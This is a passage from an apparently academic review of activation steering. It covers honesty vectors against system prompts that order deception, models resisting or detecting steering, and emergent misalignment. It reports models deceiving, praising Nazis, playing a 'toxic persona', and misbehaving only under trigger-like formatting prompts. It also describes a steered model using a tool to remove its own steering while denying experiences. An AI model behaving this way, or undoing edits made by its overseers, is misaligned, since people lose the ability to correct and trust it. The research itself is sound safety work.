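Steering can also counteract a hostile prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tests steering on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B under system prompts that tell them to be dishonest or dismissive. In the honesty scenarios, the model plays an agent that has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user asks about the mistake, and the system prompt tells the model to deflect.

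The researchers built each dense vector from 50 scenarios by training a linear classifier to separate activations under the good and hostile prompts. Its direction was usually almost the same as the difference in means, but the classifier also supplies a boundary m between the two groups. They used the vector in three ways. Fixed steering adds the same amount to every token. The other two methods first measure the token's position along the direction, ρ = h · v, where v has length 1, and change nothing if ρ is above the boundary. If ρ is below it, the edits are

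target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The target method moves every token below the boundary to the same position s. The further a token is below the boundary, the further the mirror method moves it. With m = 0, s = 4 and α = 1, the target method moves tokens at −1.5 and −0.1 to 4, while the mirror method moves them to 1.5 and 0.1. Both methods leave a token at 0.5 where it is.

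| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Honesty | Compassion | MMLU with honesty vector | MMLU with compassion vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 | 81 | – | – |
| Hostile prompt, unsteered | 24 | 25 | – | – |
| Hostile prompt, fixed steering | 75 | 78 | about 69% | about 75% |
| Hostile prompt, target method | 77 | 75 | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Hostile prompt, mirror method | 62 | 71 | 78.9% | 82.1% |

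*A judge model gave the trait scores, out of 100. The MMLU tests did not use the hostile prompts, and the unsteered model scored 82.2%.*

The three methods recovered 55% to 77% of the honesty lost under the hostile prompt, and 82% to 95% of the compassion. The answers remained coherent. The effect lasted through five-turn conversations for honesty and ten-turn conversations for compassion, although fixed steering made the model repeat itself more. The extra computation was negligible. Time per token differed by about 1%, which the researchers attribute to measurement noise.

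Most of the honesty gain came from steering the prompt tokens. Steering only the answer tokens gave honesty scores of 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when steering the prompt as well. The vector therefore seems to work largely by weakening the hostile instruction as the model processes it, and less by correcting the answer as the model generates it.

The chosen settings were strong. For honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest answers, and the mirror method used α = 4, which puts a token seven times as far above the boundary as it was below. Those standard deviations come from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do, but the edits still push the model well past a normal honest state. The researchers apparently chose the layer and strength on the same scenarios they report results for, so the scores in the table may be somewhat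 too high.

Herbster and colleagues then applied the same honesty vector to tests that were not used to build it. One was MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. Honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and to 75.5% with the mirror method. In Qwen, they rose from 63.2% to 78.4% and 76.0%, respectively.

They also used Among Us, a game in which two impostors win by deceiving the other players, the crew. Unlike the hostile prompts, the game doesn't directly instruct the impostors to lie, but lying helps them win. Steering only the impostors towards honesty cut their win rate from 51% to 5% with the target method and to 20% with the mirror method.

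An impostor could lose because it is more honest or because it plays worse, and the win rate alone doesn't show which. Herbster and colleagues rule out worse play because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. But in their own tests, the target method with the honesty vector lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points. The 20% result is more convincing because the mirror method lowered the score by only about 3 points. In Qwen, the target method lowered the score by less than 1 point and the crew's win rate still rose well above its unsteered level, so loss of capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Counting the impostors' false statements would show more directly whether steering made them more honest.

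These tests also differ from jailbreak tests because the hostile prompts were fixed and the vector came from prompts of the same kind. No attacker rewrote the prompts after seeing how the steered model responded, as happens in adaptive attacks. The results show that steering can counter a known type of bad instruction and some unplanned incentives to lie, but not that it would stop a determined attacker.

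### Target, condition, dose and layer

The protective results and the audits are compatible, partly because they measure different outcomes. Herbster and colleagues built an honesty vector and measured honesty, while Li and colleagues built vectors for openness or self-awareness and measured answers to harmful requests. The same vector could improve honesty and also make the model answer more harmful requests. Herbster and colleagues leave refusal to future work, and a more candid or more compassionate model might well refuse less often. Any vector meant as a safeguard needs an audit for harmful compliance as well as a test of the trait it targets.

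Conditional steering reduces side effects only if the condition separates the cases that need correcting from those that don't. In Llama, activations on neutral text often fell around or below the honesty boundary, so the target method also edited ordinary exam questions, and the MMLU score dropped by 16 points. In Qwen it dropped by about 0.6 points. Like the target method, the JSON vector of Xiong and colleagues adapts its size to each token, but its condition concerns formatting, so it acts on harmful and harmless requests alike.

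Steering strength is hard to compare across these experiments because the researchers use different units, but it clearly matters within each one. Herbster and colleagues also steered Llama away from insulting answers. With fixed steering at the strength that restored civility, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to ordinary requests over the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. A figure of 50% would mean no loss. With the target and mirror methods, the figure stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength.

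The choice of layer may partly explain why the side effects of steering differed in size between the studies. Herbster and colleagues searched every layer and found the best results at layers 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama and at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen, with weak effects near either end. O'Brien and colleagues used layer 6 of 32 because their SAE reconstructed activations best there, but that layer is not necessarily the best one to steer. They had also trained SAEs at five other depths in Phi-3 Mini, and repeating the refusal experiment with those would show how much the layer contributed to the side effects.

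## Models that correct themselves while being steered

A steered model can also abandon the steered answer without being attacked. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sometimes stops mid-answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and starts a better answer while the steering is still on. They call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR).

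### How attempts are scored

The researchers asked five assistant models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, and steered the answers towards unrelated topics. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For each answer, they picked a random SAE feature, excluding the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers to that question, and added its decoder direction to the residual stream at every generated token. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability, though it also mentioned a law of optics.

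A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly announced a restart. It scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for answering the question and avoiding the feature's topic. In the probability example, the two attempts scored 0 and 75. An answer counts as ESR if its last attempt scores higher than its first by any amount, so

ESR rate = (share of answers with a restart) × (share of those that improve)

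Models restart their answers only within a narrow range of steering strengths, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering produces gibberish. The researchers therefore tuned the strength for each feature until first attempts averaged about 30 points, compared with 88 to 92 for unsteered answers.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Answers with a restart | ESR rate | Share of restarts that improved |
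|---|---|---|---|
| Steered along SAE features | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Steered, 26 linked features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Steered, 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Steered, told to monitor itself | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |
| Steered along dense vectors for Wikipedia articles | 5.4% | 3.6% | 67% |

*The last column is the second divided by the first.*

The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers, and their ESR rates were below 1%. Across all models, none of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first.

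Model size may explain this, but only one model had more than 27 billion parameters, and it differed from the others in other ways too. The researchers steered it at 41% of its depth, compared with 48% to 62% for the others, partly because its self-correction was easier to interpret there. Steering earlier in the model leaves more layers in which it can compensate. This model's SAE also came from a later layer, so its directions may not have had their labelled meanings at the layer where the researchers added them. Dense vectors produced a similar ESR rate, which suggests that this mismatch didn't cause the restarts, but that test included only 278 answers.

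### The 26 features and two ways to get more restarts

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in self-correction by shuffling Llama-3.3-70B's unsteered answers so that each followed the wrong question. They found 26 features that responded differently to matched and mismatched pairs. Removing all 26 during steering cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. Each of the two main conditions had almost 4,900 answers, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

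It's less clear what these features do. Only 14 of the 26 were significantly more active on off-topic text, and their labels include hesitation markers and acknowledgments sections in academic papers. On 20 held-out questions, removing the eight features that were more active on on-topic text reduced restarts at least as much as removing the other 18, which doesn't fit the idea that the features simply detect off-topic text. The held-out test is also small. Removing all 26 features lowered the ESR rate there from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three answers.

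Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect, raising restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. But the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at about half, so the model tried again more often without getting better at recovering. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the instruction may simply have encouraged it to write restart phrases. Smaller models responded less to the instruction.

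The researchers found the same split when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example answers that wander off topic, admit it and then answer properly, and the researchers trained the model only on the part from the admission onwards. As these examples rose from 10% to 90% of the training data, restarts became steadily more common, but the share that improved stayed flat. The lack of improvement is more striking because the examples covered the same 38 questions as the test. However, the model was not steered during training, so it never had to produce a good answer under steering.

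### Reading the text or sensing the edit

A model could restart because it has read its own off-topic text, without detecting the edit. To test this, the researchers took the openings of steered answers and let an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continue them. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections improved the answer. Under continuous steering, the figures were 2–3% and about 50%. The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts less likely to happen and less likely to improve the answer.

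The model's recovery after a restart is harder to explain. In 447 ESR episodes, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance, although the steering was still on. When the researchers instead gave the steered model an equally long on-topic opening, its continuation scored 30.4, and with no opening it scored 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, some internal resistance to the edit, or selection. An answer counts as an ESR episode only if its later attempt scored higher, while the comparison continuations weren't filtered this way.

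### Whether models detect injected concepts

Other researchers have asked models directly whether someone has edited their activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", added a dense vector for a word to their activations, and asked whether they detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before the word appeared in its answer and then named the concept.

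*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the test on Gemma-3-27B with 500 concepts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier turn whose text was fixed, then switched the steering off before asking about the injection, so the model couldn't infer the injection from anything it had written. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested seven models before and after fine-tuning them to report injections.

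| Study and model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma-3-27B | 38.2% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no explanation | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same model, given a document on how detection could work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa, seven models before fine-tuning | 0–8.1% | – |
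| The same models after fine-tuning | 43.3–95.5% | 0% |

*Only Lindsey's figure requires the model to name the concept. Those for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are probabilities of answering "yes".*

These rates depend heavily on the prompt. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 trials suggested detection. Users don't normally warn a model about injected thoughts, so this low rate is probably the better guide to how often a model would detect a deployed edit.

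Results for moral words are mixed. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Gemma never detected "karma" or "irony", although the "irony" vector visibly affected its answer. A readout from one of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's last layers identified "truth" 86% of the time in the best of 24 prompting conditions. However, these vectors represent words as topics, not how much weight a model gives to a value.

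Researchers also dispute what the models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that told the model in the prompt to be obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections, and neither could reliably tell prompting from injection when offered both as answers. The researchers conclude that the models may be responding to anything unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also reports strong sensitivity to the prompt, though it finds some detection that its controls don't explain.

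Being able to detect an edit doesn't seem to help a model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The versions trained to detect injections gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This is partly because the originals produced incoherent text at high steering strengths, while the trained versions still gave fluent wrong answers.

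A model with tools might use them to undo an edit. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes giving OLMo-2-32B a tool that removes steering. When steered at full strength towards a negative state, the model used the tool on about 35% of turns, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% with random directions. It sometimes did so while denying that it had any experiences. The tool's name mentions resetting the context, so text with a negative tone might make the model more likely to call it even if the model hasn't detected an edit.

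### Moral edits in long answers

ESR may be rarer when models are steered with moral features. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant content. AE Studio, where most of them work, confirms in its summary, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, that they did not test steering towards harmful content. They also dropped features with abstract labels, because models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal, and this probably excluded most moral features. No published study seems to have measured ESR with moral or value features.

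When steering makes a model discuss cooking in response to a question about closets, the answer is plainly wrong. A utilitarian answer to a dilemma still addresses the question, so the model has less to correct. Herbster and colleagues' honesty and compassion vectors kept working over several turns in Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the most restarts.

A model might resist an edit more if it promotes something safety training discourages. The closest evidence comes from *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality steering. A vector for self-interest raised that trait's score by only 4.9 points, from 7.7 to 12.6, while a vector for carelessness raised its trait's score by 81 points. The researchers attribute the difference to alignment training, but a poorly built vector would produce the same result. The scores also don't show whether the model ever began a self-interested answer and then withdrew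 it.

Even if moral steering triggered ESR at the same 3.8% rate, this would barely change an average. Gradual fading is a bigger concern, because an answer could open with the steered values and drift back to the model's usual ones without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect gradual recovery, but they didn't use it for their results because a human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to answers that the judge had rated 8 or higher.

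Most of the moral experiments could not have detected a steering effect that fades during an answer. Yu and colleagues calculated questionnaire scores from the probabilities of a single token. Xu and Sun scored free-text answers, but gave each whole answer one score per theory. Suppose steering raises a care score by 0.30 in the opening sentence, 0.15 in the middle and 0.02 in the final recommendation. Scoring only the opening would give an increase of 0.30, and averaging over the whole answer would give about 0.16, although the recommendation hardly changed.

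The effect of steering does not always fade over the course of an answer. *VERS* (2026) describes steering a reasoning model at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer to make it express less doubt. Over 120 mathematics questions, the effect was as strong late in the answers as early on. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering briefly at the start, often at a single token, keeps much of the effect of steering throughout. The steered opening becomes context for the rest of the answer. In McKenzie and colleagues' prefilling test, the opening had the opposite effect because it was visibly wrong. A moral opening could have either effect, depending on whether the model treats it as a position to develop or a mistake to fix.

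For moral reasoning, the most suitable existing measure is probably the framework drift rate, which tracks switches between ethical theories within an answer. Huang and colleagues use it in their study of moral reasoning trajectories. They also built dense vectors from the difference between stable and unstable trajectories to reduce drift. In one of their two set-ups, the edit doesn't reach later layers or the written text, so they treat the measured reduction as an upper limit on what steering could achieve.

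Researchers testing a moral edit could score the opening, middle and conclusion of long answers separately, and subtract the unsteered model's score for each part. In some runs, they could switch the steering off after the opening to see how much of the later effect comes from the text already written. They would also need enough answers to observe rare restarts. At a rate of 3.8%, 78 independent answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one restart, while eight give a 27% chance.

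## Narrow edits that change conduct broadly

An edit can also affect behaviour far beyond the examples used to build it. The clearest cases come from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

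Researchers usually measure the effect with a few open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on prompts outside the training domain. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for it:

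shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% is therefore a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on capability tests, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8-27B may have been hard to train this way, because the added weights changed the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers.

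### A toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal change behind the effect. They first showed that the effect doesn't require training on code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects also made it broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not.

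They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features trained on the middle layer of the base model:

1. Run both models on 44 open questions and average each feature's activation.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o along each of these at a dose of 0.4, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
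4. Try doses from 0.05 to 0.75, use the highest one that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten strongest features.

The strongest was feature 10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona". It fires on quotes from morally dubious characters in web text and on jailbreaks in chats, especially instructions to play a character without rules. A random jailbreak of this kind activated it more strongly than a random ordinary request 96% of the time.

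Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering away from the feature suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The researchers chose the features and steering strengths using the same 44 questions on which they report results, so the increases in misalignment are probably somewhat inflated. The suppression results are less prone to this problem because the researchers selected features and strengths mainly using the original model.

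Wang and colleagues also have evidence for why fine-tuning strengthens this feature. Fine-tuning lowers a loss, which is smaller when the model gives the training answers a higher probability. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona, without any training, lowered the loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost every good-advice one. A character that GPT-4o had already learned from its pretraining text therefore makes bad advice easier to predict. If fine-tuning strengthens that character, the model also takes on the character's other habits.

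### Repair is quick but may be incomplete

Developers can try to prevent the damage by steering the model during training, or to undo it with further training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature did not return to its original level.

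Dubiński and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could then give aligned answers to the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code data. Mixing good and bad training data hid the problem in the same way. A GPT-4o model trained on a mix with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

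*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that repair also seemed almost immediate in its experiments at first, largely because response lengths differed. With lengths matched, the models could be misaligned and repaired repeatedly. The 35 steps in GPT-4o are therefore good evidence of how fast the behaviour disappears from a set of questions, but much weaker evidence that training has removed its cause.

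### Single features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the feature search in four open models. They compared versions fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security advice with versions fine-tuned on sound advice in the same field. For each model, they picked 25 to 39 suggestively labeled features from those that differed most, then steered aligned models along each one.

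| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

*All four are instruction-tuned versions. The steering results allow at most 10% incoherent answers.*

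Only 25 of the 126 chosen features caused misalignment. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered along random features from the same pool of strongly shifted ones. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, these caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features, so the misalignment is not just a general effect of disturbing these models. Each rate in the table comes from 240 answers to eight questions and is the best result from many features and steering strengths, so small differences between steering and fine-tuning mean little. Gemma 3's 62% is too high for the small sample and this selection to explain.

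### Vectors taken from a fine-tuned model

Dense vectors can also spread misbehaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues built a vector from the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing its direction made several misaligned models less so. But that vector came from broadly bad answers. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a vector from a narrow task would have the same effect.

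They fine-tuned a model on the insecure-code dataset, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 programming requests, without the answers. For each layer, the vector v is the fine-tuned version's average activation minus the original's. They added 3v to the original model's activations at each of two to four neighbouring middle layers, for every prompt token and the first few steps of the answer. They tested the steered model on StrongREJECT (313 harmful requests) and HEx-PHI (300). An answer counted only if it was both harmful and coherent.

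| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

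The unedited models gave harmful answers to at most 4.3% of requests. In Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers increased in all 16 categories of the two tests, including fraud, malware and disinformation. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice also raised the rate of harmful answers in that model. The steered answers contained less stray code than the fine-tuned models' answers, which would make them more usable.

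Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning, but they didn't compare equal doses. Each layer's vector contains the whole shift that fine-tuning had produced by that layer, and the edits add up. If neighbouring vectors are similar, adding 3v at four layers shifts the residual stream about twelve times as far as fine-tuning did on average. The result also depends heavily on the settings. In a separate test that added the vectors at layers 0 to 15, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of StrongREJECT requests at a multiplier of 1, 37% at 2.5 and none at 5, where the text had broken down. The researchers also report two rates, 23.3% and 33.6%, for what appears to be the same main setting. The gap between them is three times as large as the gap between steering and fine-tuning on that test.

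The best control in the study is a vector from secure code. At the same multiplier, it produced no harmful answers, and nearly all its answers were coherent. This shows that the training data matters, but the researchers did not give the two vectors the same length. If secure code shifted the activations less, its vector was also a smaller edit. A random vector of matched length would have been a useful control too, because Korznikov and colleagues had found that even random directions can weaken safety training.

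The tests also match the paper's title poorly. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment normally means that a model behaves badly in response to innocent questions. Cao and colleagues note that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse harmful requests. Earlier work had also already shown that steering for harmless purposes can weaken refusals. For open questions, better evidence comes from the persona-feature results and from an earlier experiment the paper cites, in which Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) steered a model towards writing vulnerable code and got harmful answers to unrelated prompts.

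### Wide spread and precise control

The effects of these edits carry over to situations unlike the data used to construct them, which researchers want from a moral edit. But the effects also spread to other behaviours. A care vector should change advice about a sick neighbour as well as answers to questionnaire items, without changing the model's honesty or its respect for the law. A vector made from insecure code that also makes the model help with fraud generalizes widely but has very little specificity.

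The effects may spread partly because fine-tuning changes a model in much the same way on all kinds of prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. The average shift on programming requests would then include much of the shift that affects other conversations.

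The effects also spread unevenly across behaviours. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. No single feature matched the mix of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the standard eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts on at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Training on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions across their eight models, but discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18. A researcher who checked a moral edit with one overall safety score could miss such a change.

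### Edits towards good conduct

Most evidence that internal edits can produce good conduct comes from repairing misaligned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines features in GPT-4o that were weakened by training on bad advice. The feature whose activation fell most is active on explanatory writing and on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. Raising it at a dose of 0.4 in the misaligned models cut both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1%. Yet many of the features that best repaired these models had little effect when the researchers lowered them in the original model. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, unlike the toxic persona feature, which drives misalignment directly.

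Vetter and colleagues got similar repairs in open models. Raising a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice. None of this shows that an edit can improve an ordinary model, because the original models already score close to zero on these tests and have almost no room to improve. The honesty vector of Herbster and colleagues comes closer to showing this. It made Llama-3.3-70B more honest in tests unlike the data used to construct it, but they built it for honesty and measured mainly honesty.

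The evidence from fine-tuning is stronger. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model that had no safety training and gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They trained each version on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to requests about one topic, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful version gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often on a broad safety test, and the models also improved in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. However, the test counts harmful answers, so a model that generally refused requests would also score well.

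*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes training that rewards beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The training improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But training a model to behave well doesn't necessarily protect it from later bad training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), narrow fine-tuning misaligned all the models that pretraining had made better behaved.

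### A moral value or a character

The toxic persona feature looks more like a character than a value. It responds to role-play instructions and produces a recognizable voice. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 along its jailbreak persona feature, the model called itself a "harmful assistant" and sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. It still used "harmful" in the ordinary sense, which suggests that the edit changed the role it played more than its understanding of right and wrong. The conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found also fits a character better, since a request for a Python string gives a model no reason to value human life less.

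The line isn't sharp, because a character can hold moral views. Gemma 2's strongest feature made it prescribe how men and women should behave. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote their safe answers under four sets of principles, including a consequentialist and a deontological one, and asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics and deference. Consequentialist training increased agreement with utilitarian statements and reduced agreement with deontological ones, and deontological training did the opposite. These shifts occurred even when the training covered only harassment or illegal acts. The researchers conclude that each model took on a distinct ethical persona, not just that of a generic good assistant. But the training answers may have contained each theory's vocabulary, and agreeing with a statement is weak evidence of how a model will act.

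Asking a steered model to judge other people's acts would help show whether it is playing a villain or has different values. A model playing a villain could recommend fraud and still call it wrong when a stranger commits it, whereas a model with different values should judge the stranger differently too. Moral vectors need a similar check, because a care vector might work partly by strengthening the helpful assistant persona. Yu and colleagues built foundation vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two of the models in which Vetter and colleagues found persona features. Researchers could remove any overlap with those features from the care vector, as Li and colleagues did with the refusal direction, and measure how much of its effect on moral judgments remains.

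## Making a feature edit permanent

A steering vector normally has no effect when someone runs the model without the steering software, but a small change to the weights can reproduce many steering edits exactly. A permanent edit therefore doesn't have to change the model any more deeply than steering does.

### Storing a vector as a bias

For token t, let h be the residual stream just before a layer's feed-forward network, m the activations of the network's units, W its output matrix and b its bias, a fixed vector that the network adds for every token. The stream after the layer is

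h′ₜ = hₜ + W mₜ + b

Steering with the vector αv at every token then gives

h′ₜ + αv = hₜ + W mₜ + (b + αv)

Replacing b with b + αv therefore gives every later layer the same input as steering does, and the answers are the same apart from rounding errors. Llama-3.1-8B has no bias term there, but a new one would add only 4,096 parameters to the model's 8 billion. The edit is then part of the model that people download.

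A steering vector keeps all its faults when it is stored in the weights. A loyalty vector that also raises authority scores, or that works only under some wordings, will still have that problem. Anyone who knows the vector can also undo the edit by subtracting it.

A bias can only store an edit that is the same for every token of the prompt and answer. Yu and colleagues added their foundation vectors only to the last token of a question, so storing those vectors as biases would create a different edit, with effects that their experiments didn't measure. Other kinds of edit need other changes to the model:

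| Edit | Change to the residual stream | What would store it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector at every token | αv | A bias |
| Remove direction d at every layer | −(d · h)d | Removing d from everything that writes to the stream |
| Clamp an SAE feature at a | (a − f(h))d | A bias and one extra unit |
| Steer only if a classifier flags the prompt | αv or nothing | Building the classifier into the model |

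The second row works because the stream contains no d if nothing adds it. In the third row, the bias adds a·d, and the extra unit computes f(h) with the SAE's encoder weights and writes it along −d.

### A weight edit that depends on context

An edit that applies equally in every context is a crude way to give a model a value. Concern about suffering should affect advice to someone in pain, but not the answer to a question about file formats. A lasting edit should therefore vary in strength with context, and an experiment on mathematics shows how the model's weights can make this happen.

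Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Qwen often repeated the same lines of reasoning until it reached the length limit. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

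Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It subtracted the average activation on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1. This is a dense vector, u.
3. In each of two layers, it picked the 64 feed-forward units that added most to the stream along u on looping text.
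4. It changed each unit's output vector wⱼ to wⱼ − 6(u · wⱼ)u.

A unit that used to add 1 along u now adds −5, so it pushes the model away from looping whenever it is active. If cⱼ = −6(u · wⱼ) for the edited units and 0 for the rest, the edit adds

(c · mₜ)u

to the stream in each edited layer. Suppose two edited units have c values of −3 and −1.2. When their activations are 1 and 0.5, the edit adds −3.6u. When both are inactive, it adds nothing.

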